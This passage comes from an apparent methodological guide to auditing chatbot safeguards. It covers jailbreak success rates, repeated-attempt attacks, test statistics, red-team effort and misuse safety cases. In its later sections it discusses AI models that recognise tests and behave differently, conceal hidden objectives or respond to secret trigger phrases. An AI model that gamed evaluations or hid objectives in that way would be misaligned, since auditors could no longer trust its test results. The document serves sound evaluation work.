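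OpenAI complained that GAO had not consistently separated ChatGPT's contribution from the investigators' own. GAO did not concede the point and referred to its description of the method. OpenAI also replayed the requests behind 325 responses on its newer GPT-6 Astra and reported more refusals and safer answers. Nobody outside the company has verified this result. The replay also used a fixed set of old messages, whereas a real user would have changed the next message after each new refusal.

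GAO got past the safeguards of Claude and ChatGPT, while FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak on either developer's model. These results are compatible because the tests differed. GAO tested older consumer versions, which Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026) lists as Claude 4 and the GPT-5 series. GAO's investigators could also adapt to each refusal and needed only one usable plan, whereas a universal jailbreak has to work on 54 of 72 requests.

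Secrecy kept the developers from preparing for GAO's tests, but it also made the findings hard to use. Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* quotes a letter in which Anthropic asked for more detail so that it could reproduce the results and improve its safeguards. An auditor can test without warning and still give the developer the full logs afterwards.

### When two success rates can be compared

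Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The first, conceptual coherence, requires the rates to estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare. Comparing two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another would be pointless, however many patients took part. The second, measurement validity, requires each rate to measure its quantity accurately.

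Their main example is a study in which a new jailbreak method succeeded on 89% of requests and an established one on 31%. The researchers collected 392 replies to each request with the new method and picked the most promising, but took only one reply with the established method. A request with a 1% chance of success on each try has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries, so the comparison is weak evidence about which method is better.

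Repeated attempts may explain many of the high success rates reported for jailbreaks. Chouldechova and colleagues asked an old open model harmful questions without a jailbreak, 50 times each, at a setting that makes its answers more random. At least one attempt succeeded for 83% of the questions. An earlier study had reported 88% for the best of 17 jailbreak methods on the same model. The two studies used different judges to decide whether an attempt succeeded, so these figures are not strictly comparable.

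The number of tries can also reverse a ranking. Suppose an auditor tests Model M and a rival, Model N, on 100 harmful requests. Model M has a 5% chance of giving harmful help on each try, whatever the request. Model N never gives way on 90 of the requests, but on the other ten it gives way 80% of the time. If every try is independent, the expected results are:

| Tries per request | Model M: requests that succeed at least once | Model N |
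|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 8% |
| 2 | 9.8% | 9.6% |
| 10 | 40% | 10% |
| 50 | 92% | 10% |

Model M looks safer to a tester who tries once and far more dangerous to one who tries 50 times. Both testers would be right about what they measured, but the bottom rows are more accurate for a novice with 40 hours.

The judge can do the same damage, and the size of its effect follows from a formula that Chouldechova and colleagues give:

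> measured rate = (share of harmful replies that the judge catches × true rate) + (share of harmless replies that it flags × (1 − true rate))

Suppose 10% of Model M's replies and 6% of Model N's are actually harmful. Model M's harmful content is buried in long, polite answers, so the judge catches only half of its harmful replies. It also flags 1% of the harmless ones. Model N's replies are blunt, so the judge catches 90% of the harmful ones, but it also flags 5% of the harmless ones. The measured rates are 5.9% for Model M and 10.1% for Model N, so Model N appears worse even though it is safer.

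Using the same judge for both models doesn't prevent this, even if the judge's overall accuracy is good. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, a judge is 80% accurate on each of two systems with true rates of 50%, yet the measured rates are 46% for one and 60% for the other. They recommend reporting the judge's error rates separately for each system and attack method. An auditor can then use them to solve the formula for the true rate.

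Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, is easy to misread because some of its figures cover a single attempt and others cover many. For prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that the AI processes, the tracker gives the chance of a compromise within 15 attacks. The news site iAfrica reports 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% for an open Nvidia model. Those two figures are comparable if the attacks and the judging were equally fair to both models. Neither is comparable with the tracker's 6.2% for biological misuse of Gemini 4 Neon, which is the chance for a single attempt at a different kind of harm. Over 15 independent attempts, that 6.2% would grow to about 62%. Gray Swan also found that chemical and biological safeguards weaken under sustained pressure, so a per-attempt figure may overstate how well they work.

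### When to stop and what to keep

A stopping rule has to fit the question. To find out whether a bypass exists, the team can stop at the first success. To measure how many novices out of 20 succeed, all 20 have to finish, because stopping at the first success would distort the rate. A team that keeps going "until we find something" will report a success or nothing, and readers won't know how hard it tried. The rule should also cover what happens if an account ban ends someone's work early. A ban means a safeguard worked, so the auditor should count that person as stopped and not quietly issue a new account.

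The log should include failed attempts, because they are the only evidence of how hard the successful one was. For each attempt, it should record the time, the account, the full conversation, the safeguard that seemed to intervene and the judge's verdict. Some causes will remain uncertain, and testers can record these as "unknown". In GAO's tests, for example, two of the companies removed parts of the chat histories, and GAO could not tell whether safeguards or errors were responsible.

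### Rare inputs from innocent users

Unusual inputs can come from users who aren't looking for a weakness, such as a retired teacher who pastes 300 pages of family letters into Model M and asks about an old medicine. A test of such inputs uses no jailbreaks or clever rewording.

The simplest method is to change one property at a time. The auditor writes a question with a known safe answer, places it after 10, 50, 200 and 400 turns of ordinary conversation, and compares the replies. If the answers get worse only beyond 200 turns, length is the likely cause. The auditor can also compare replies to a clean file and a damaged copy. Simulated users help too, as long as the model playing the user is told to behave innocently.

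There are at least three failures to look for. Model M may give dangerous advice, it may refuse a harmless request, or a safeguard may fail to run, for instance because a classifier can't open a file that the model has just read. If the question was harmless, this third failure doesn't change the answer, so an outside auditor would probably miss it and should ask the developer how each classifier handles files it can't open.

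The auditor should never combine results from innocent conversations and attacks into one failure rate. If Model M fails in 30 of 100 attacks and none of 900 innocent conversations, the combined rate of 3% hides the 30% failure rate under attack. The auditor also has to weight the innocent cases by how often they occur in real use, which usually only the developer knows.

### If the model recognises the test

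A model may recognise a test from its wording, from questions that appeared in its training data, or from an implausible situation, such as a customer whose first and only message asks for a weapon. If the model then behaves more carefully than usual, the test underestimates the danger to the public. If it instead treats the request as an exercise and complies, the test may overestimate the danger. In both cases the result is accurate for tests, but the auditor no longer has grounds to apply it to real users.

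The auditor can use Anthropic's distinction between observational tests, which examine how a model behaves, and causal tests, which examine what changed its behaviour. Suppose the auditor sends Model M 200 requests written as exam questions and the same 200 as part of believable conversations. If two of the exam questions and 12 of the conversations produce harmful help, the style of the request probably matters, and the auditor should rely on the results from the conversations. Roughly equal results would be somewhat reassuring, though Model M may have recognised both sets as tests.

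When the developer shares the model's written reasoning, the auditor can search it for remarks about being tested and compare runs that contain such remarks with runs that don't. A lack of remarks is only weak evidence that the model didn't suspect a test, because a model may not write down everything that affects its answer. New questions and accounts with a normal history of use make the model less likely to recognize a test.

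The developer's staff can recognise a test too. They can easily spot an account that belongs to a known audit firm, pays with a company card and sends only biology questions, which is another reason to test covertly. Covert testing may break the product's terms of use, so the auditor should get written permission to run a test within the next three months, without disclosing the dates or the accounts.

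### A test design for Model M

An auditor can't ask 20 amateurs to pursue a dangerous biology task, so the auditor looks for a harmless laboratory procedure close enough to the forbidden subject that Model M refuses to help when someone asks plainly. If Model M helped with a plain request, the test wouldn't measure the safeguards. Safeguards may be weaker at the edge of a subject than at its centre, so this design could overstate how often novices would succeed at the real task.

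| Decision | Choice for Model M |
|---|---|
| System | Public chat application, every safeguard on, ordinary paid accounts, 20 fixed questions each morning to detect changes |
| Task | The stand-in procedure, with ten key steps listed in the confidential annex |
| Novices | 20 people with no biology training beyond school, each with one account, $500 and 40 hours; they may use any published jailbreak |
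| Comparison group | 20 similar people with the same time and money, but only a search engine and an older model |
| Specialists | Two experienced jailbreakers with 40 hours each, reported separately |
| Innocent inputs | 2,000 conversations: 800 long ones, 600 with damaged or unusual files, 600 in mixed languages |
| Judge for the task | Two biologists who score each person's written procedure without knowing which group it came from |
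| Judge for the innocent inputs | Two language models from different companies; people read every reply that either flags and 200 that neither does |
| Success | At least five of the ten steps correct |
| Stopping | Each person stops on handing in a procedure, after 40 hours or when a ban closes the account; the study continues until all 40 have finished |
| Records | Every conversation, with times, bans and failed attempts; the developer gets the full logs afterwards |

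The auditor includes a comparison group because of the objection Anthropic raised to GAO's tests. If six novices succeed with Model M and five succeed with a search engine, Model M has added little. The auditor sends the developer a hash of the plan before recruiting anyone. The auditor then validates the automated judges on 300 labelled replies, including at least 100 harmful ones and some in each language and file format.

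Testing twenty novices could refute the claim that fewer than one in 100 succeed, but twenty is too few to confirm it. Similarly, 2,000 innocent conversations are too few to confirm a very low failure rate.

The claim covers only novices using published jailbreaks, so it doesn't cover the specialists. Their work matters because somebody could publish a similar method next month. If the specialists find a jailbreak, the auditor reports it to the developer at once. Before the fix arrives, the auditor also gives the method to five new novices, who try it under supervision on the same stand-in task. Their results will show how much of the protection depends on nobody posting the method online.

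## What a clean test result proves about rare failures

Testers may find no failures in Model M, just as the developer says it found none with its own 3,000 prompts. A clean result puts an upper limit on the failure rate, and the more independent trials the testers ran, the lower that limit is.

### The bound from zero failures

Suppose every prompt has the same chance p of producing a harmful answer, and no result affects another. The chance that n prompts in a row produce no harmful answer is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

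> (1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n

The 3 in the bound 3/n comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. For 0 failures in 3,000 trials, the bound is about 0.1%, or one harmful answer per 1,000 prompts. If users send Model M 10,000 similar requests a day, the clean result is compatible with ten harmful answers a day.

A 95% upper bound of 0.1% means that if the true failure rate were higher, fewer than one in 20 tests of this size would come back clean. It doesn't mean that the true rate has a 95% probability of being below 0.1%. The bound covers only failures that the judge detects. If the judge catches three in four harmful replies, the bound on the true rate rises to about 0.13%.

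The auditor's own tests are smaller. If all 800 long conversations come back clean, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.37%. Supporting a claim of fewer than one failure in 100,000 would take about 300,000 clean conversations. If none of the 20 novices succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as 14%. To support the claim of fewer than one success in 100, the auditor would need 299 novices who all fail, which at 40 hours each is nearly 12,000 hours of work.

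### Prompts that resemble each other

Test writers often produce prompts from templates by changing a few words at a time. Suppose Model M's 3,000 prompts come from 60 templates with 50 variations each. If Model M refuses one variation, it will probably refuse the other 49 too, so they add less information than 49 unrelated prompts would. Statisticians describe this with a correlation, which is 0 if the variations are independent and 1 if they always give the same result. The design effect is the factor by which the correlation shrinks the sample:

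> design effect = 1 + (prompts per template − 1) × correlation

With a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.2 = 10.8. The 3,000 prompts then provide about as much information as 278 independent ones, and the bound rises from 0.1% to about 1.1%.

Putting an effective sample size into the exact formula is only an approximation. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, advises against it and recommends modelling the clusters directly, for example with a beta-binomial model, which gives each template its own failure rate. For Model M, the beta-binomial bound with the same correlation is about 0.46%. It is lower because failures under this model concentrate in a few bad templates, and 50 variations of a bad template would probably expose it. The auditor could reasonably report both figures, but 0.1% is too optimistic by either method.

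An auditor can't estimate the correlation from a clean test, because all 3,000 results are the same. The auditor has to use other data, such as results from an older version of Model M that failed more often.

Kaur gives an example of confusion about what counts as a trial. Anthropic's report on Claude 2 stated that four of 328 test prompts had produced a reply worse than a standard refusal, which gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% of prompts. But Anthropic had sampled five replies to each prompt and didn't report how many of the 1,640 replies were bad. The report therefore left out the failure rate per reply, which is the rate that matters to users.

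### How far a clean result should shift belief

Kaur's paper, a single-author preprint from July 2026, also asks how much a clean result should change anyone's mind. Its central idea is the "evidential ceiling", the largest factor by which one result can shift the odds between two hypotheses about a model, given a fixed testing budget. Under one hypothesis the model fails at an unsafe rate, and under the other at an acceptable rate, which Kaur usually sets at half the unsafe one. For a clean test, the factor is a likelihood ratio:

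> ratio = [(1 − unsafe rate) ÷ (1 − acceptable rate)]^n

A ratio of 1 means the result is no evidence either way, and a ratio close to 0 is strong evidence of safety. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If the unsafe rate is 0.1%, a clean run gives a ratio of 0.77, so someone who had thought the safe and unsafe rates equally likely would now give the unsafe rate a 44% chance. If the unsafe rate is 1%, that chance falls to about 7%.

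| Unsafe rate | Ratio after no failures in 520 prompts | Ratio after one failure | Clean prompts needed to shift the odds tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.07 | 0.15 | 458 |
| 0.1% | 0.77 | 1.54 | 4,602 |
| 0.01% | 0.97 | 1.95 | 46,049 |
| 0.001% | 0.997 | 1.99 | 460,514 |

The last column follows from a formula for the sample size:

> n ≈ −ln(target ratio) ÷ (unsafe rate − acceptable rate)

For a tenfold shift, the target ratio is 0.1. Kaur derives the target from how bad each kind of mistake would be. A regulator who starts from even odds and thinks releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay needs a hundredfold shift. That takes 915 clean prompts at an unsafe rate of 1%, but 92,097 at 0.01%.

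The same formula gives the rate below which no feasible benchmark helps. If testers can run at most 100,000 prompts and want a clean result to at least halve the odds, that rate is about 0.0014%, or one in 72,000. Kaur doesn't claim that any particular harm is this rare, since nobody has measured the rates well. For Model M, 3,000 clean and independent prompts would shift the odds tenfold only if the unsafe rate were above about 0.15%. With an effective sample of 278, the rate would have to be above about 1.7%.

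Kaur also calculates that, with 520 prompts, a single failure and a clean result are equally strong evidence when the unsafe rate is 0.133%. The failure is stronger evidence below that rate, and the clean result is stronger above it. Above about 0.27%, even one failure in 520 is evidence of safety, because an unsafe model would probably have failed more often, though a clean result is stronger evidence. This comparison concerns failure rates. If the developer claims instead that Model M cannot produce a certain answer, one reproducible failure refutes the claim, and no number of clean prompts can prove it.

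The mathematics is simple, as Kaur acknowledges, so readers can check it. The assumptions are more doubtful. Setting the acceptable rate at half the unsafe one matters fairly little, because even an acceptable rate of zero would only halve the number of prompts needed. Assuming that prompts are independent matters much more, as the templates showed.

The test prompts also have to resemble those in real use, because otherwise a clean result doesn't limit how often the model could fail there. Kaur compared AdvBench and a similar benchmark with 9,089 real user queries. By two measures of text similarity, the benchmark prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. But the queries came from ordinary users, so the benchmarks could still be close to what attackers send.

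Kaur then examined eight test suites with between 250 and 2,100 prompts. Seven are large enough that a model with a 1% failure rate has less than a 5% chance of finishing without a failure. All eight are too small to meet that threshold for a model with a 0.1% failure rate, which has a 59% chance of finishing AdvBench without a failure. The suites are also too small for comparing models. If an old model failed 1% of the time and a new one failed half as often, the chance of detecting the improvement would range from 15% to 59%.

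This audit covers only the size of the suites and uses assumed failure rates. Two of the eight suites don't count harmful replies, since one measures needless refusals and the other consists of multiple-choice questions. The audit is good evidence that current suites are too small to test for rare harms, but it provides little evidence about their quality.

### When the opponent searches

Attackers search deliberately, so they might find in an afternoon a prompt that a random test would almost certainly miss. Their chance of success is therefore better modeled by hours of searching than by random sampling. Model M's red team reportedly found no universal jailbreak in 200 hours. If such a team finds jailbreaks at a constant average rate, the chance of finding none in 200 hours is e^(−200 × rate), which falls to 5% at 0.015 jailbreaks an hour. With that rate as an upper bound, attackers who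 spend 10,000 hours on the public product could expect to find up to 150. To lower the bound to one jailbreak, the red team would need to search for 30,000 hours without success, which is about 15 people working full-time for a year.

The assumption of a constant rate can be wrong in either direction. The rate may fall as searchers use up the obvious ideas, in which case 150 is too high, or it may jump when somebody publishes a new technique or a better search tool. Some attacks may also take a long time to develop. Model M's five contractors each worked 40 hours, so an attack that takes one person 60 hours could not have appeared in the test, even though the hours add up to 200.

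Kaur extends the likelihood ratio to attackers by treating a whole campaign as one trial, even if an expert sends 100 prompts, each based on the last reply. How much a failed campaign shows depends on how often the same method breaks unsafe models and how often it breaks acceptable ones. If it breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, one failed campaign multiplies the odds that the model is acceptable by nine, about as much as 4,400 clean prompts would at an unsafe rate of 0.1%. If it breaks 90% and 85%, the odds rise only 1.5-fold. These percentages are illustrative, and estimating real ones would require trying the method on a model with a known weakness. Kaur observes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the result.

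For Model M, the 200 hours therefore count as at most five independent trials, and as only one if the contractors shared their ideas. Nobody has reported how often the contractors' methods break a weak model, so the auditor can't tell how strongly their failure to break Model M supports the claim that it is safe.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) reach a similar conclusion without statistics in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. They argue that tests can establish the minimum a model can do but not the maximum, and that testing for misuse works only if evaluators search better than attackers. In one example, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of software flaws in the original test. When other researchers gave the same model better tools, it exploited 71% of them in one attempt and all of them in several attempts. This example concerns abilities rather than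 safeguards, but a search for jailbreaks can also miss what a better search would find. They think evaluators can probably outperform amateurs but perhaps not states, so a safety claim limited to amateurs is easier to support.

Attackers can also send the same request many times. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) models each harmful request as having its own fixed chance of success per attempt. After many attempts, the share of requests that the model still resists shrinks in inverse proportion to a power of the number of attempts. If that power were one half, 100 times as many attempts would cut the share to a tenth. The developer of Model M counted only one reply to each prompt, so its result of zero doesn't show how quickly resistance falls with repeated attempts.

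### Forecasting the worst case from near misses

A prompt that Model M refuses may still have a small chance of producing a harmful answer on another try. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these chances to predict failures that nobody has yet seen. Their method has four steps:

1. Take a sample of prompts and estimate each one's chance p of producing the harmful answer, either from the probabilities that the model assigns to words or by sampling many replies.
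2. Convert each chance to a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high.
4. Fit a straight line and extend it to the number of prompts expected in use.

Suppose that one in 100 prompts to Model M has at least a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, and one in 1,000 has at least a one-in-a-thousand chance. If p is the worst prompt's chance of producing a harmful answer, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts then halves −log p. If this pattern continues, the worst prompt in 10,000 will have a chance of about 3%, and the worst in 100,000 about 18%. A test of 1,000 prompts with one reply each would probably have produced no harmful answers.

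Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to predict the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all sample sizes, it was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method. Most of these tests measured the chance that the model would produce one specific sentence, which is only a stand-in for useful instructions. Jones and colleagues also assumed that attackers don't adapt and that test prompts and later prompts come from the same source.

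Later tests have had mixed results. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), estimates from 30% of 7,725 prompts reliably approximated the worst-case risk in the other 70%. But the prompts were made by paraphrasing each of 309 requests 25 times and were split at random, so nearly every request must have appeared in both groups. That is a much easier test than predicting new kinds of attack.

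In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tested Jones and colleagues' method on real user prompts labelled "toxic". Their forecasts of the highest chance that a reply would begin with an offensive word were too low for all eleven models. They explain that the method works only if the highest scores keep following a straight line and the test sample includes the kinds of prompt that cause the worst failures. If one prompt in a hundred million is dangerous, a test of a million prompts will probably contain none, while ten billion prompts in use will contain about a hundred. An offensive first word is a much milder failure than help with a weapon, but a rare kind of jailbreak missing from the test sample would cause the same problem.

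Small samples can also produce patterns that disappear in larger ones. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) measured how quickly very toxic replies become rarer as toxicity increases. With 2,000 prompts, disturbing a model's inputs seemed to change this measure substantially. With 30,000 prompts, the effect was about 30 times smaller, even though the first result had passed a standard statistical check.

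A forecast is most useful to an auditor as a warning. If it predicts failures within a month of normal use, the developer has a reason to act before they happen. A reassuring forecast is weaker evidence because it depends on the sample containing the right prompts. Model M's auditor can't read word probabilities through the public application, so the developer would have to provide them or run the forecast itself.

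### The limits of reliability testing

Engineers faced the same problem with aircraft. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered software that must fail no more than about once in a billion hours. By the rule of 3/n, showing this with 95% confidence would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Running 1,000 copies at once would still take about 340 years.

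Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion with a different argument in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. Someone with no other information who sees a system run for 1,000 hours without failing should expect only about an even chance that it will run for another 1,000 without failing. Stronger confidence has to come from other evidence, such as how the engineers built the system.

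Adding backup systems doesn't remove the difficulty. Butler and Finelli pointed out that the combined reliability of several programs depends on whether they fail independently, which testing can't feasibly establish either. The same objection applies when a developer multiplies the miss rates of its chatbot's safeguard layers, because doing so assumes the layers fail independently.

One advantage chatbots have over aircraft software is the number of trials. With two million conversations a day, Model M could accumulate three million in a day and a half, enough to bound the failure rate at one in a million if none failed. But someone would have to recognise any failures, and the users would already have received the harmful answers. Monitoring real use is probably the only practical way to establish very low bounds for innocent inputs, but it doesn't help with an attack that nobody has tried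 yet.

### What formal proofs can cover

A proof of robustness covers every input in a defined set, including those that nobody has tested. For example, researchers can prove that changing the pixels of a particular image by less than a stated amount will not alter a classifier's answer. A proof of robustness is different from a cryptographic proof that a developer ran a certain test.

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar et al., 2023) describes a defence for chatbots against attackers who add meaningless text to the end of a harmful request to confuse the safety filter. The defence runs the filter on the full prompt, then on the prompt with the last token removed, then the last two, up to a fixed number. It blocks the prompt if the filter flags any version. If the added text is no longer than that number of tokens, one of the versions is the original request, so the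 defence blocks the attack whenever the filter flags the original.

The guarantee holds, but it doesn't cover requests that the filter already misses or that an attacker rephrases. The extra checks also take time and can produce more false alarms. A proof that Model M never gives a novice material help would first need a mathematical definition of material help, but Model M's auditor had to define it with a confidential list of ten laboratory steps. An auditor can use a proof about one filter as evidence for that filter, but should be very sceptical of a developer that calls its whole chatbot "provably safe".

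### Properties that a model could hide

Larger tests and better searches don't help if a model behaves well only because it is being tested. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) build their main argument on this possibility in a position paper from May, *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*. Governments increasingly want evidence that a model has no hidden objectives, but a model that conceals such an objective during every test produces the same record as a model that never had one. In Kaur's terms, the likelihood ratio is 1, so even a million clean tests would be no evidence either way.

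Seth and Sankarapu propose adding evidence from inside the model, such as the results of a probe, a simple program that checks the model's internal signals for signs of deception. They cite a study in which probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive replies and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones. Outside auditors rarely have the access needed to run probes, and Seth and Sankarapu accept that the methods are too immature to settle the question alone. A probe may also respond to something that occurs alongside deception rather than to deception itself.

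The best reply is that the argument fully holds only if the model conceals its objective perfectly. Suppose Model M had a hidden objective, recognised 99% of tests and misbehaved whenever it failed to recognise one. If it judged each test independently, it would have about a 0.004% chance of getting through 1,000 tests undetected. Realistic tests and monitoring of real use can therefore provide some evidence that a model has no hidden objective. This reply is weaker if one clue lets the model recognise every test. Behavioural tests are almost useless if the model misbehaves only after a secret phrase that no tester would type.

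Another reply is that a developer may not need to prove the absence of a hidden objective if outside controls limit the harm the model can do, whatever its aims. Seth and Sankarapu correctly answer that this is a different claim, but a claim about harm would be enough for many decisions about Model M.

Seth and Sankarapu accept that behavioural tests are enough to establish bounds on robustness and to show that a model has a capability. Their objection therefore doesn't apply to a claim about extreme inputs if the claim concerns observable results under stated conditions. Examples include "Fewer than one in 100 novices succeed within 40 hours" and a failure rate for conversations of more than 200 turns. Both need large enough samples, and the results could still mislead if Model M recognises the tests.

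The objection applies to both "No phrase will ever unlock Model M" and "Model M has no hidden wish to help attackers". If the developer's only evidence for either claim is a set of clean tests, the auditor should report that claim as unverified.

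## From the effort of bypassing safeguards to a level of risk

If specialists need 40 hours to get past a model's safeguards, a regulator still can't tell whether the model is safe to sell. That also depends on how many people would spend 40 hours on a bypass and what they could do afterwards. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) acknowledged that red-teaming could measure how hard it is to reach a dangerous capability, but that relating this difficulty to overall risk needed more research.

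*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, by Clymer, Weinbaum, Kirk and colleagues, proposes a way to estimate risk from the effort of bypassing safeguards. It describes a hypothetical developer whose model could give dangerous help if it had no safeguards. The developer measures how long a bypass takes and converts the result into expected harm.

### Measuring the time a bypass takes

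Experts on the threat first write harmful requests covering each stage of causing the harm, in the proportions a real attacker would need. They keep these requests from the team that builds the safeguards so that it can't tune the safeguards to them. If the original requests are too hazardous to show a red team, the developer can use milder ones, but it has to justify the substitution, for example by showing that it trained the safeguards to refuse both sets equally thoroughly.

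The red team then tries to get the requests answered. Its members may reword requests, split them into parts or start with the easiest ones. A grader scores each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for an answer as helpful as the model would give without safeguards. For each member, the developer plots the number of requests fulfilled against the time spent evading safeguards. One member's curve might show two requests fulfilled after 10 hours and 30 after 50 hours.

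The developer combines these curves and extends them beyond the hours tested. Because the extension is uncertain, Clymer and colleagues prefer that the developer keep testing throughout the model's release, perhaps by paying outsiders for jailbreaks.

### Testing bans and patches separately

Testers who keep losing their accounts have less time to look for jailbreaks. So in the main test, the developer leaves accounts open, tells testers when the system would have banned them, and adds time to their scores for each ban. A separate red team measures how much time to add by trying to open new accounts despite the identity checks. Experts adjust the result for illegal methods that the testers can't use. If a new account takes six hours and a tester would have lost four accounts in 20 hours of work, the time plotted on the curve is 44 hours.

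Model M's auditor counts a ban as the end of a novice's attempt, so results from the two methods need adjusting before anyone combines them.

The hypothetical developer patches every 24 hours by retraining the model and its classifiers to stop newly discovered jailbreaks. An attacker who finds a jailbreak might use only a few answers before the next patch, while a red-teamer could get the whole set of requests answered in that time. In the test, the developer therefore also patches after every three fulfilled requests, the most that experts think a novice could use in a day. If testers rarely find jailbreaks, the developer can collect more data on patching by making several variations of one that worked and giving them to different testers.

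The limit of three requests is questionable because an attacker who can save 30 answers in an afternoon and use them over two months loses nothing when the patch arrives.

### Turning time into expected harm

Clymer and colleagues use an uplift model, a calculation of how much harm the AI adds. Experts estimate the number of attempts a year, the damage per success, how long attackers would keep trying, and their chance of success without AI. Tests of the model's abilities help them estimate the chance of success with the unguarded model. The expected harm is then:

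> harm per year = attempts per year × damage per success × average chance of success

The average accounts for how long different attackers persist. The added harm is the harm with the safeguarded model minus the harm with no AI assistant.

Safeguards reduce harm by increasing the time attackers need to reach the same chance of success. Suppose an attacker needs 40 answers and can use two a day, which takes 20 days with the unguarded model. If bypassing the safeguards adds 30 days, the work takes 50. An attacker willing to spend 60 days would still finish, but one who gives up after 30 would have only 24 answers if the bypass time is spread evenly, the same progress as 12 days with the unguarded model.

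An auditor should check the published equations before using them. The equation for harm with no AI uses the success curve for the unguarded model. This is almost certainly a misprint, since it would make the added harm negative whenever safeguards slowed attackers down. The equations also allow a heavily guarded model to appear safer than no AI, in effect assuming that attackers would keep struggling with the model instead of going back to a search engine. The developer should therefore keep the estimated chance of success at or above the chance without AI.

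### A calculation for Model M

Suppose people make 1,000 attempts a year at the dangerous biology task. Without Model M, 0.1% succeed, or one a year. With the unguarded model, 0.3% would succeed, or three a year, so it would add two successes a year.

If 5% of actors would pay the cost of a bypass, 50 attempts get the unguarded model's help and 950 do not:

> (50 × 0.3%) + (950 × 0.1%) = 1.10 successes a year

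The added harm is 0.10 successes a year, or one every ten years. This calculation simplifies the uplift model by assuming that each attacker gets either full help or none.

The developer's threshold is 0.2 added successes a year. The auditor should check that the developer applies it to added successes rather than total successes, because the total would exceed 0.2 even without Model M.

### How fast the developer has to respond

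If someone publishes a working bypass, later attackers can use it without paying the cost of finding it. The added harm then rises to a yearly rate of 2.0, and the total for the year depends on how long the bypass works:

> added harm = (0.10 × share of the year with working safeguards) + (2.0 × share without them)

| Time without working safeguards | Added successes that year | Below the threshold of 0.2? |
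|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | Yes |
| One week | 0.14 | Yes |
| 19 days | 0.20 | At the limit |
| One month | 0.26 | No |

The time adds up over the year, so three separate one-week collapses would give 0.21.

Clymer and colleagues give their developer three policies. The developer releases the model only if the estimated risk is below the threshold. It keeps testing after release, and the testers may search the internet for jailbreaks or buy them on black markets. If the estimate rises towards the threshold, the developer improves the safeguards or restricts access within a month, a period Clymer and colleagues call arbitrary.

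Clymer and colleagues check the month by simulating the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak. With their example values, a month is fast enough because the risk takes three months to pass the threshold. It takes that long because people in the simulation work on an attempt for a long time before they succeed. Model M's calculation assumes that the extra successes begin at once, so a month is too slow. The simulation also tracks the current yearly rate, which for Model M would pass 0.2 on the first day. An auditor has to ask which assumptions fit the threat. Clymer and colleagues accept that a month is too long if a jailbreak lets someone cause large-scale harm within days, and leave such threats as an open problem.

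Real response times vary. OpenAI says it took no more than one business day to fix flaws that American government testers had found in its ChatGPT Agent. Those flaws let attackers get past the agent's security protections, so jailbreaks for dangerous information may not be fixed as quickly.

Anthropic suspended Fable 5 because of a US government order of 12 June 2026, then trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It restored access on 1 July, 19 days after the order. Attackers couldn't use the model during the suspension, so those days don't count as exposure. The episode shows that a developer can cut off access quickly, but not that it would do so without a government order. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* disputed that a narrow potential jailbreak justified recalling the model.

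A patch can also make the product worse. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* reports that the new classifier rejects harmless programming requests more often and that users had already complained about the restrictions. A developer in that position has a commercial reason to delay a broad patch.

### The claims in the safety case

The safety case connects the measurements and policies through four main claims:

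- **C0:** With its safeguards, the assistant does not raise one class of risk by more than a stated threshold.
- **C1:** The only way it could do so is by helping novices along one particular route to harm.
- **C2:** If the developer keeps the safeguards and follows its policies, the risk from that route stays below the threshold.
- **C3:** The developer will keep the safeguards in place and effective for as long as the model is on offer.

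C2 needs the most evidence. The developer has to show that it can correct problems within a month, that its tests don't underestimate the risk a month ahead, and that the current forecast is below the threshold. For C1 and the inputs to the uplift model, the evidence is mostly expert assessment, so an auditor needs to know who the experts were and what they saw.

### Where the inputs come from

Model M's 0.3% success rate is hard to measure. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends that studies of harmful uplift recruit enough people to have at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter. Having that chance of distinguishing 0.3% from 0.1% would take about 13,000 people in each group, by the standard formula for comparing two proportions. A developer will therefore have to estimate the rate from stand-in tasks and expert judgement.

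If the developer relies on a smaller study that found "no significant difference", the auditor should ask for an equivalence test, which checks whether the effect lies within limits set beforehand. For expert estimates, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) includes a procedure that sets a plausible minimum and maximum before choosing a final probability, then checks whether that probability and its rise over the baseline seem realistic. An auditor can ask for both the range and the final number.

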